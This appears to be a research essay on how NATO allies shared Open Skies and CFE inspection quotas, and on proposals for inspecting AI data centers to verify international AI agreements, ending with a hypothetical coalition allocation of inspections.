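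Spitzer pointed out that the Open Skies Treaty has no provision for suspending obligations toward a single member. Several Western governments nevertheless supported Georgia on the status of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which drew them into the dispute with Russia. Neither Georgia nor Russia gave way, and the members made no observation flights from 1 January 2018. They kept their crews in practice with training flights, many of them bilateral.

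The treaty's fallback rule keeps the previous year's distribution of flights when members cannot agree. As written, it would have carried the 2017 distribution into 2018, and Spitzer did not explain why this did not happen. The commission had also been unable to take decisions from January 2011 to July 2012, while Greece and Turkey disagreed over how to list Cyprus's application on the agenda. That period included the autumn when members would normally have approved the flights for 2012. Spitzer reported no general halt to flights then, so members may have kept the old distribution or used an informal arrangement.

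The deadlock ended on 22 October 2018, when the commission agreed on the flights for 2019 after Russia dropped its request to fly over Georgia. A month earlier, Russia had hosted the certification of two new observation aircraft near Moscow. Spitzer thought Moscow and Washington both had a reason to end the deadlock because they had spent money on new equipment. The dispute over one flight had stopped all flights for a year, after about a hundred in 2017.

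### After the American and Russian withdrawals

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty in six months. Washington had long accused Russia of breaking it, and NATO's secretary general also criticized Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. The European allies did not follow the United States in withdrawing. Heiko Maas, Germany's foreign minister, called the withdrawal wrong and said that Germany would stay, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* reported.

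If the United States still had its 2017 share of flights over Russia when it left, its departure in principle freed 16 of the 42 for other members. But a member could not make more flights than it had to accept, and the partners that had relied on American planes would have had to find others. Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, two researchers in Hamburg, warned in a report cited by The Moscow Times (2021) that the exit would hurt the European allies, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites.

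The remaining members discussed the 2021 flights on 5 October 2020, before the American exit took effect. Germany again moderated. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said afterwards that the flights had been successfully distributed (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*).

After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still photograph Russia. Moscow expected them to pass the images to Washington, although the treaty reserves the images for its members. Ryabkov asked the allies to confirm in diplomatic notes that they would follow this rule, and said he was disappointed by their response. Russia announced its own withdrawal in January 2021 and left that December.

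Russia's exit removed the main reason for the allies to bargain over flights. Of the 32 remaining members, 26 belonged to NATO and had agreed not to fly over one another. The other six were Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Finland, Georgia, Sweden and Ukraine. It is unclear how the members then treated Belarus, which had shared its quota with Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, unarmed observation planes could not safely fly over Ukraine.

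## Sharing CFE quotas after Russia stopped accepting inspections, 2007–2026

Until 2007 Russia accepted about 50 CFE inspections a year. Under the Vienna Document it had to accept at most 18 visits a year, and those were less thorough. The CFE Treaty was therefore the allies' main way of checking Russian forces on the ground.

On 14 July 2007 President Vladimir Putin gave notice that Russia would stop applying the CFE Treaty in 150 days unless its limits were changed to Moscow's satisfaction. The suspension began on 12 December, the Arms Control Association reported in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. Russia would no longer supply data or host inspections, and it no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's limits, though it said it had no plans for a "massive buildup".

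The CFE Treaty allows a member to withdraw but has no clause on suspension. Russia argued that a state with the right to withdraw could also take the smaller step of suspending the treaty (Boese, 2008, *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension*). NATO called Russia's suspension a unilateral measure that the treaty did not provide for.

Russia said its aim was to save the treaty system. In a statement that the OSCE (2007) published, its delegation called suspension "not an end in itself" and blamed NATO for holding up the revised treaty of 1999. But General Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the Russian General Staff, had complained a month earlier that the treaty let the United States constantly monitor Russian troops. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* suggests that the inspections may have been the Kremlin's main target. If so, ratifying the revised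 treaty might not have brought the inspectors back.

### The decision to continue

The allies had agreed on their response on 15 November 2007 in the High Level Task Force, NATO's policy body for conventional arms control. They would take the "high road" and keep exchanging data and requesting inspections while they saw what the suspension meant in practice. Most thought they could keep this up only for a limited time, according to *CFE* (2007), a leaked report from the U.S. Mission to NATO.

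Canada had first wanted to withhold its own data from Russia, on the principle of reciprocity. It had also considered declaring an early "material breach", a legal finding that can entitle other members to suspend a treaty. It later concluded that the allies could better justify a response once they had seen the practical effects. France also wanted to gather evidence first, but several allies replied that Russia had already made its intentions clear. Turkey, Britain, Canada, Poland and Romania planned to file legal objections to protect their right to act later.

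On 12 December NATO announced that its members would not respond in kind "at this stage". They supplied their yearly data that week, but Russia did not. Russia sent the other OSCE members a separate report on its forces, which was less precise about weapons and their locations.

### The allocation of 19 December 2007

A week after the suspension began, the VCC met to divide the inspections for 2008. Russia had just declared no objects of verification, so the committee had no current figure for Russia's passive quota. The leaked cable from the U.S. Mission to NATO describes how the committee proceeded.

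The chairman first allocated inspections of countries other than Russia. Seven members of the eastern group were outside NATO and still applying the treaty: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Ukraine. He proposed one inspection for each ally and a second for nine allies with larger claims: Britain, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Romania, Turkey and the United States. He then noticed that only eight inspections remained for these nine. The committee agreed to drop Romania from the list, which had the smallest entitlement of the nine on a scale the allies had adopted earlier.

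If "each ally" meant all 22 NATO members in the treaty, eight allies received two inspections each and fourteen received one, for a total of 30. This was much more equal than the 1992 division, when the United States took 45 of 251 inspections, or 18 percent. The same share of 30 would have been five, but the United States received two. Giving every ally one inspection used 22 of the 30, which left only eight to bargain over.

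The cable does not explain how the allies drew up the scale. They cannot have used the 1991 counts of military objects alone, because the nine included Greece but not Spain, the Netherlands or Denmark, which had declared more objects than Greece that year.

Next, the allies bid for the supplementary inspections on the flanks and for three paid inspections in Ukraine. They turned to Russia only after that, using its data from the previous year.

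The United States came away with the following.

| Country | Type of inspection | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | Ordinary | 1 |
| Ukraine | Ordinary | 1 |
| Ukraine | Paid | 1 |
| Russia | Ordinary, unrestricted | 2 |
| Russia | Ordinary, at units also open to supplementary inspections | 2 |
| Russia | Supplementary | 2 |
| Russia | Supplementary, if no other ally claimed them | Up to 4 |

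Six of its nine definite inspections were in Russia, so two-thirds of the American share depended on Moscow changing its mind.

Under the 1996 flank agreement, the United States could use its two supplementary inspections without waiting for another ally, because they matched two ordinary inspections at the same group of sites. Four of the ten supplementary inspections that Russia had to accept each year were still unclaimed. The cost may have deterred governments, or they may have doubted that Russia would admit anyone.

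Germany suggested postponing the Russian part of the allocation because the committee had no new data and did not know whether Russia would take part. The chairman answered that the High Level Task Force had told the allies to keep implementing the treaty and that allocating inspections in Russia was part of that. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey strongly agreed. Germany then said it was not opposed and had raised the point only for practical reasons.

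The allocation was provisional, and the committee could revise it depending on what Russia did. Old data would probably not have changed the number of inspections much, because at the ordinary rate of 15 percent, Russia would have had to lose about seven objects before its quota fell by one. Choosing sites was a bigger problem, since a team working from the previous year's declaration might have found that a unit had moved or closed. But postponing the decision would have left the allies without a plan if Russia had relented in the spring, and Moscow might have taken the delay as a sign that the allies accepted the suspension.

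The committee's experts also discussed a paper on what counts as an inspection site. In 1992, a dispute over this question had led Russian escorts to keep American inspectors out of shared areas. Romania had proposed new wording for the paper. The American delegate objected that it implied that the site diagram defined the site, when under the treaty the site determines what the diagram must show. Under Romania's wording, a host might have shrunk the area open to inspectors by drawing a smaller diagram. Romania accepted the old wording, and NATO staff were to circulate the paper for adoption unless an ally objected by 31 January. Germany, Canada, France and Britain also asked the Americans about joint training for the revised treaty, so they evidently thought it might still take effect.

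### Requests and refusals in 2008

CFE inspections usually resumed in March after a winter lull. In the spring of 2008 several allies asked to inspect sites in Russia, and Russia refused every request, NATO government officials told Boese that April. No other member, not even Belarus, had followed Russia in suspending the treaty.

On 28 March NATO had offered Russia a package of "parallel actions". In the *NAC Statement on CFE*, the allies promised to move ahead with ratifying the revised treaty while Russia took agreed steps over its forces in Moldova and Georgia. They hoped continued implementation would make it easier for Russia to accept the package.

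In May the Netherlands pressed the High Level Task Force to consider the alternatives, including separate talks with Russia on what might follow the CFE Treaty. No ally supported the Dutch ideas. Some argued that if NATO stopped implementing the treaty, Moscow would have an easy way out and the rest of the system would be weakened. Norway told the Americans privately that carrying on was not difficult and sent the right message, according to another leaked cable from the U.S. Mission to NATO (2008). The American delegate agreed that the allies could not continue implementing the treaty indefinitely, but wanted them to weigh the drawbacks of each alternative first.

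The requests continued. A German team was due to start an inspection in Russia on 8 July, a month before war broke out between Russia and Georgia. When Russia refused the inspection, Germany protested at length in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's forum in Vienna, and the French delegate deplored Russia's conduct, according to *JCG*, Scoop's copy of an American cable.

In early September 2008 Russia turned down a Romanian inspection. It then refused a Turkish inspection planned for 8 to 13 September, citing its notice of July 2007. It also refused an American request of 11 September. According to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *CFE/JCG September 16* (2008), Turkey and the United States reported at the meeting that followed that Russia had refused them, and seven other allies joined in: Germany, Greece, France, Romania, Italy, Britain and the Netherlands. Germany's delegate warned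 that other states might also stop complying. The Russian delegate did not respond.

Three allies had made requests within about two weeks. They may have planned the requests together, although early September was also a normal time to inspect. The cable does not mention the VCC.

By reporting the refusals together, the allies made them a matter for all treaty members. Otherwise, each refusal might have remained a dispute between Russia and one government. The allies also built up the evidence that France had asked for in November 2007. Governments that had filed legal objections could now cite which states Russia had turned away and when. A request that Russia refused at once took very few resources, because no team had to travel.

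The allies' protests may also have helped keep other members in the treaty. According to Scoop's *CFE/CSBM*, Russia again provided no CFE data at the December 2008 data exchange, but participation was otherwise high. However, states such as Armenia and Azerbaijan had their own reasons to want information about their neighbors, so the protests may have made little difference.

According to these accounts, none of the requests got a team into Russia. In Koulik and Kokoski's probability model, 50 random inspections have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one violation if one site in twenty is in violation. Without inspections, the allies had to rely on satellites, Open Skies flights and the few Vienna Document visits. The Jamestown Foundation argued that CFE inspections could have warned of Russia's preparations against Georgia. That is possible, but a team would have had to choose the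 right bases at the right time, and routine visits in the summer of 2008 might have missed the preparations.

### The end of the treaty, 2011–2023

The allies continued to honor the treaty toward Russia for almost four years after it stopped accepting inspections. Each December from 2007 to 2010, they still owed Russia their data but received none in return, and Russia kept the right to inspect their forces.

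In November 2011, the United States and its allies announced in coordinated national statements that they would stop applying the CFE Treaty toward Russia. They would no longer send Russia data, notify it of military activities or accept its inspections, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty*. They would still meet all their obligations to the other members. According to NATO's *Conventional arms control*, the allies also said they would reverse the decision if Russia returned to full implementation.

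The VCC could therefore still divide inspections of the seven eastern treaty members, besides Russia, that were outside NATO. If their quotas had stayed at the December 2007 level, the allies would have had about 30 inspections a year. Allied teams could still practice on real bases, but they could no longer inspect Russia, which most of them had wanted to inspect since 1992.

Withholding data from Russia may also have hurt it less than it seemed to, because the allies still owed the same information to Belarus, a close Russian ally that could pass it on. In *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, Zagorski (2024), an arms control researcher in Moscow, cited a press report that the United States wanted to close this route when the allies suspended the whole treaty in 2023. He wrote that Washington also reportedly wanted more freedom to deploy forces, particularly on NATO's northern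 flank.

In March 2015 Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group, so the allies could no longer confront it there. They could still inspect Russia under the Vienna Document until January 2022, when Russia stopped accepting those inspections, citing COVID-19. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) reports that by March 2025 both Russia and Ukraine had also left the document's yearly exchange of data.

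After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO and EU countries and like-minded states adopted a policy of "no business as usual", which they tightened after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Graef, the policy excludes military inspections in Russia and Belarus. Even if Russia had dropped its COVID-19 argument, the allies would have had to change their own policy before sending a team.

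Graef dates Russia's formal withdrawal from the CFE Treaty to May 2023, whereas Zagorski reports that Russia completed it on 7 November. Russia probably decided to withdraw in May and finished its notice period in November. The NATO members that were party to the treaty also suspended it on 7 November. In 2007 they had objected that the treaty contained no right to suspend, but in 2023 they cited their rights under general international law and argued that they could not keep observing limits that no longer bound Russia.

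Belarus suspended the treaty in May 2024. NATO reports that Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova have also done so. It does not list Ukraine, the only other treaty member outside the alliance. By NATO's count, treaty members carried out almost 6,000 on-site inspections under the treaty.

### The VCC and the verification centers in late 2026

NATO no longer presents the VCC as a separate committee. In December 2022 it still called the VCC the main body for decisions on implementing conventional arms control, and said that it met "as required". By May 2026 NATO's forum for arms control was the Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Committee, which combines the work of the VCC, the High Level Task Force and a committee on proliferation.

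NATO gives no date for the merger. In February 2013 it agreed on the mandate of a committee with a very similar name, but that committee was meant to prepare talks with Russia on tactical nuclear weapons, according to Meier's *NATO agrees on new arms control body*. The VCC probably stopped being a separate committee between December 2022 and May 2026, unless NATO's earlier description was already out of date. The merger ended the 1990 arrangement in which one committee made policy and another coordinated inspections.

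The new committee has far fewer inspections to divide among the allies. They no longer have any CFE inspections, and their own policy rules out Vienna Document visits to Russia and Belarus. Russia and Ukraine were among the countries they competed most to inspect in 2008, but Russia is now closed to them and Ukraine is at war. Allies could still duplicate one another's visits elsewhere, but they compete so little that they have less need for a committee to prevent this.

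NATO said in *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* (April 2026) that it still helped its members implement the Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the suspended CFE Treaty. For the CFE Treaty, the help it describes is training. Its school at Oberammergau still offers courses related to all three agreements, and most of the courses are open to partner countries.

National centers teach the same skills. The Bundeswehr Verification Center's *International Course Schedule 2026* lists these courses, among others, at Geilenkirchen in western Germany.

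| Course | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection, based on the CFE Treaty | 16–27 March |
| Open Skies | 13–24 April |
| Vienna Document | 22 June–3 July and 26 October–6 November |
| Recognizing major weapons and equipment | 5–16 October |

The CFE course trains inspectors and escorts and includes two practice inspections. Participants learn to find a unit in the exchanged data, use their rights on site and write the report, as their predecessors did in 1992. The Vienna Document course prepares them to work in multinational teams. The Open Skies course covers shared flights and leased aircraft, using Germany's new observation plane, an Airbus A319, as the example. The center charges no fees. Its equipment course takes up to 20 people from NATO members, Austria and Switzerland.

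The center published this schedule in January and warned that it might cancel courses, so the list shows planned courses, not how many inspectors Germany trained. Germany also uses these staff for other work, including courses on the safe storage of small arms and ammunition.

The United States has kept some of its procedures too. In April 2025, almost 18 months after the allies suspended the treaty, the U.S. Air Force certified that its instruction *Implementation of, and Compliance with, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (2020) was still current. The 39-page instruction requires every American air base in Europe included in the last U.S. declaration under the treaty to keep a plan for receiving inspectors and to review it each year. The certification may have been routine, and it does not show that bases still rehearse inspections.

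## Who would inspect AI data centers: the proposals of 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have published proposals for verifying international agreements on AI, and most would send inspectors into data centers. These buildings hold thousands of specialized chips, which companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections.

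Researchers have proposed many measures for verifying international AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) described options for three policy goals, and Koopmanschap and Barten counted up to a hundred measures in a 2025 report by Scher and Thiergart. Researchers have written much less about who would employ the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, mostly left that question aside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took no position on whether an international institution should carry out the verification.

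### Counting the chips

The simplest agreement would cap the total computing power at a site. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues described how inspectors could check this. A team would visit a declared data center and confirm that its computing power was below the agreed threshold. To do that, it would have to count the chips, identify their types and add up their computing power. This is similar to counting tanks. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues chose New START, the arms control treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

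Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to look at the building's layout, its stock of hardware and how the machines are connected, since fast links let thousands of chips work together on one model. Electricity use offers another check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so a site that declared 10,000 of them but drew 30 megawatts might have undeclared hardware. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, does at nuclear sites.

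The numbers are far larger than in the CFE Treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Harack and colleagues think that inspectors could not examine all the world's AI chips at frequent intervals, so they would reserve physical inspections for three purposes:

- a full check of the hardware when a data center first comes under the agreement
- repeat checks of small parts of it, after maintenance or in a challenge inspection
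- random checks, if inspectors can verify some of the chips' activity only on site

Sampling would make the repeat checks easier. Koulik and Kokoski's formula also works for chips, so 300 random checks would give the same 95 percent chance of catching a site with one chip in a hundred missing or fake, whether the site held 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Chips also break down often, and an operator could tamper with the system while replacing one. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to be present for replacements, and say that nobody has yet studied how much this would slow a data center down. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that starts with inspectors having continuous access to the chips, backed by tamper-proof cameras. This would be closer to a permanent posting than to a CFE team's short visit.

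*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as usable now. The main drawbacks of inspection are that it takes a lot of labor and cannot show what happens between visits.

### Checking the work

The CFE Treaty limited the number of tanks, so inspectors at a base just had to count them. A count of chips shows only how much computing a site could do. The same chips can train a permitted model, train a forbidden one or forecast the weather, and they look the same whichever they are doing. If an agreement restricts how states use their chips, inspectors also have to check that use.

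Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to test:

1. The operator produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says it did.
2. Those models, data and code meet the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test.
3. The declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centers.
4. Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

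They apply this only to "large-scale" work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

To test the first and third claims, inspectors could start with the operator's record of what it ran. They would rerun a small part of that work on computers they trust and check whether the results match. They would then use power meters or other sensors to estimate how much computing the whole site had done, and compare that estimate with the declared total. A large gap would suggest undeclared work.

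The estimate would have a margin of error, and an operator could hide more work within it at a larger site. If the sensors were accurate to within 5 percent, the operator of a site with 10,000 chips could hide work equal to 500 chips running the whole time, which is below the large-scale threshold. At a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,000, which is above it. Large data centers would therefore need more precise sensors than small ones. Baker and colleagues think that precise estimates might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices in all, and that one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

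Inspectors could also interview staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so many people would have to keep a violation secret if it involved a whole development team. But a government could use a small, loyal group, or keep the people who knew away from inspectors. Interviews may also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Visits to declared sites do little to test the fourth claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, has identified facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, but not necessarily to a building. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts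 but may miss smaller ones. As under the CFE Treaty, challenge inspections of undeclared sites would depend on good leads.

### An international agency or national teams

An international agency for AI would probably resemble the IAEA, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as a guide for AI. The main argument for an agency is trust. Baker and colleagues point out that a host may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or tamper with equipment. Harack and colleagues add that institutions are most useful when three or more states must follow complicated procedures together.

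But an agency would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national governments instead of finding them itself. Governments could share intelligence with an AI agency, but they might hold back anything that would reveal their sources. Giving the agency its own spies would create a new risk for every member. The agency would also have to protect what it learned while being open enough for its members to trust it.

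National teams with reciprocal rights avoid some of these problems. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and New START used the same approach. Each government chooses its own inspectors, can act on its own intelligence and gets the results firsthand. The objection is that the host has to admit employees of a rival state, who have the strongest motive to steal its technology.

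If two powers inspected each other, other countries would also have to rely on what those powers reported. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an agreement between the United States and China, a country with weak intelligence services might trust each rival to check the other, because each would want to catch the other cheating. NATO's European members were in a similar position in 1990 and still insisted on inspecting for themselves.

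### Coalitions and private evaluators

No published proposal appears to describe a group of states pooling its inspection quotas for AI data centers, or to use the CFE Treaty as a model, though one may exist in this fast-growing literature. Researchers usually cite bilateral treaties or international agencies such as the IAEA as precedents. Neither requires several allies to share a limited number of inspections, which may be why pooling has received so little attention.

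A few proposals come close to NATO's joint inspections. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. This would put several nationalities on one team, as NATO's guest inspectors did, but the foreign staff would work for the office, not their own governments. Harack and colleagues describe peer certification, in which states send groups of experts to check one another. Their example is the Financial Action Task Force, whose members evaluate one another's controls on money laundering. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee audits of developers whose models exceed a computing-power threshold.

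The case for a coalition is mostly inferred from the other options. A coalition could start with existing national agencies, and its smaller members would get firsthand information without running a full inspection program. But a host might see the coalition as a single hostile bloc and worry that anything one inspector learned would reach every member.

Companies and host governments would probably accept private auditors more readily than other inspectors. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, which relies on an intermediary such as a domestic regulator. They expect hosts to prefer indirect verification because it helps protect their secrets, and inspecting states to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. A private auditor licensed by the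 host government would be another intermediary. Auditors could also start before any treaty exists, since Baker and colleagues suggest that voluntary commitments by companies could provide the first trials.

A foreign government would then have to trust an evaluator that depends on the host for its license, its access and perhaps its fees. The technical standard is demanding too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level framework for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. They consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

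### What inspectors could learn

The most valuable secret in a data center is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A data center also holds the company's training methods, its training data and whatever its customers have typed or uploaded. If the armed forces use the site, its location and workload may also be secret.

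An inspector who only walks through the building would learn little of this. Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that highly sensitive information would be visible to the naked eye, and note that American and Soviet inspectors visited more sensitive places under the 1987 missile treaty. They advise governments to keep military equipment away from AI data centers, so that inspectors do not see things they did not come to check. Even so, from a full count of the chips, a rival would learn how much computing power the host has and where it is.

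The risk is greater when inspectors check the work, because a direct test needs the model, the data and the code. Harack and colleagues propose a way to test them without showing them to the inspectors:

1. As the chips work, hardware at the site produces a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and results. Nobody can reconstruct the data from this fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment.
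2. The host later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected and control together, preferably in a third country.
3. Computers there calculate the fingerprint again. If it matches, the host has supplied the data it really used.
4. The computers run the inspecting side's tests, report the results to both sides and delete the data.

The inspecting side can also keep some of its tests secret, so that the host cannot train a model just to pass them. But the host then has to be sure that the tests do not secretly extract its data, a problem the researchers consider unsolved.

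Both sides must also be able to trust the fingerprints. Some leading chips already include confidential computing, security features that can keep data private and certify what code the chip is running. But the inspecting side would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Devices attached to the network between the chips would avoid this problem. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the strongest versions, which would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware next to the chips.

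*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, proposes recording traffic where an AI cluster connects to the outside world. Inspectors could then watch one place instead of thousands of chips, and they would not need a processor that both sides trust. The method does not check whether the declared work follows the rules. Harack and colleagues also warn that an operator might leak data through a watched connection by hiding it in digits that look like random noise.

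The table combines the assessments of Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues.

| Method | How it would protect secrets | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual check of chips and cabling | Inspectors see hardware but no data | Usable, but slow at large sites |
| Interviews with staff | Both sides agree on narrow questions | Usable soon, with uncertain reliability |
| Confidential computing | The chip encrypts data and attests to its code | Available on some chips, with serious security problems |
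| Devices on the network between chips | Inspectors receive fingerprints, not data | In development |
| Power sensors and reruns of sample work | A secure computer handles the data | Technical problems unsolved |
| Neutral data center | Inspectors receive only test results | Not built; no publicly known solution to its main security problems |

The inspection methods that are ready protect secrets well but reveal little about what a data center is computing, and more revealing methods are not ready yet. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues listed only 4.1 million dollars in grants in 2024 for one type of verification hardware and expected another 2 to 10 million dollars for related work. Most of the technical problems they identified were receiving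 little or no research.

Some tests will also need judgment. A human auditor could examine the data inside a sealed facility and report only a conclusion, but would still remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, because the operator could erase their memory afterwards, but do not know when such systems will be reliable enough. Even the full scheme would have trouble with AI models that use the internet while they work, since outside tools give data another way in and out.

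### The political position in November 2026

No government appears to have accepted foreign inspection of its data centers as part of an agreement on AI. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington in late September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's account, summarized in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. The Americans call this dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence."

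Experts expected little more than a system for reporting incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

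The two governments also disagree about international oversight. After the summit, China's foreign ministry spokesman said the country wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation or control of superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His opposition to global control makes an IAEA-style agency for AI unlikely while he is in office. It would not rule out reciprocal inspections between the two countries, but neither government has publicly proposed them.

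On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Each side could do this by describing its own methods, without letting the other examine a model or a data center.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is weak evidence for a new commitment, because the article did not explain what the guardrails were and reads like a short digest of other news. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that on 20 November Bessent described a narrower agreement,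 that a human should always be involved in decisions on major military action. This would be very hard to check by visiting data centers, because it concerns how commanders use AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the leaders met.

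US export controls on AI chips give the United States a reason to inspect foreign data centers even without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to confirm that restricted chips are where they should be, using video inspections of data centers and live walkthroughs directed by a remote auditor. The paper presents export controls as a chance to test methods that later AI agreements could use. However, a foreign buyer would accept such checks in return for chips, and the United States would not have to open its own data centers.

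## Applying NATO's methods to a coalition inspecting AI data centers

Suppose ten states and a rival state have agreed to cap the computing power at each data center. The rival has declared 200 sites. The ten may jointly make 40 inspections there each year, or 20 percent of the sites, the rate that the CFE Treaty set for its baseline period. The ten have 400 sites of their own, and one member state, State A, hosts 280, or 70 percent.

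This case is hypothetical, and no government has tried such an arrangement. The conclusions about data centers are therefore inferences from NATO's experience and from arithmetic, except where a named source supports them.

### Where AI computing is located

State A resembles the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave similar shares, about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, and found that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles. If every country except China joined a coalition, the United States would host about 80 percent of its computing power on Epoch's figures, and a larger share if other countries stayed out.

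NATO's starting formula based each ally's share of inspections on how much it hosted. In 1992 this would have given the United States, the strongest inspector, only 8 percent of the inspections, because it hosted very little. In a coalition inspecting AI data centers today, the same formula would give the strongest inspector most of the inspections.

That could change. The Carnegie Endowment called the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition, while China and the Gulf states are building. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warned that its figures for Chinese computing clusters were lower bounds, because they covered only verified systems and China discloses little.

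### Three ways to divide 40 inspections

The first column of results uses that formula. The second gives every state one inspection and divides the other 30 according to hosting share, much as the VCC gave every ally one inspection in December 2007 before sharing out the rest. The third assumes that only States A to D have agencies able to lead an inspection.

| State | Own sites | By hosting share | One each, then by hosting share | By capability |
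|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| E to I, each | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The third division looks worst for the small states until guest seats are counted. If each of the 40 teams kept two seats for guests, there would be 80 guest seats. States E to J could have ten each, and States A to D could use the other 20 to join one another's teams. State J would then see ten sites firsthand, compared with one under the second division and none under the first. However, the lead nation would choose each site, so State J could not follow up its own suspicions.

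A rule like the CFE Treaty's 50 percent limit would change the first two columns. The rival would not have to accept more than 20 of the 40 inspections from any one state, so State A would lose eight inspections under the first division and two under the second. If those two went to States C and D, the second division would give State A 20 inspections, B, C and D three each, E to I two each, and J one.

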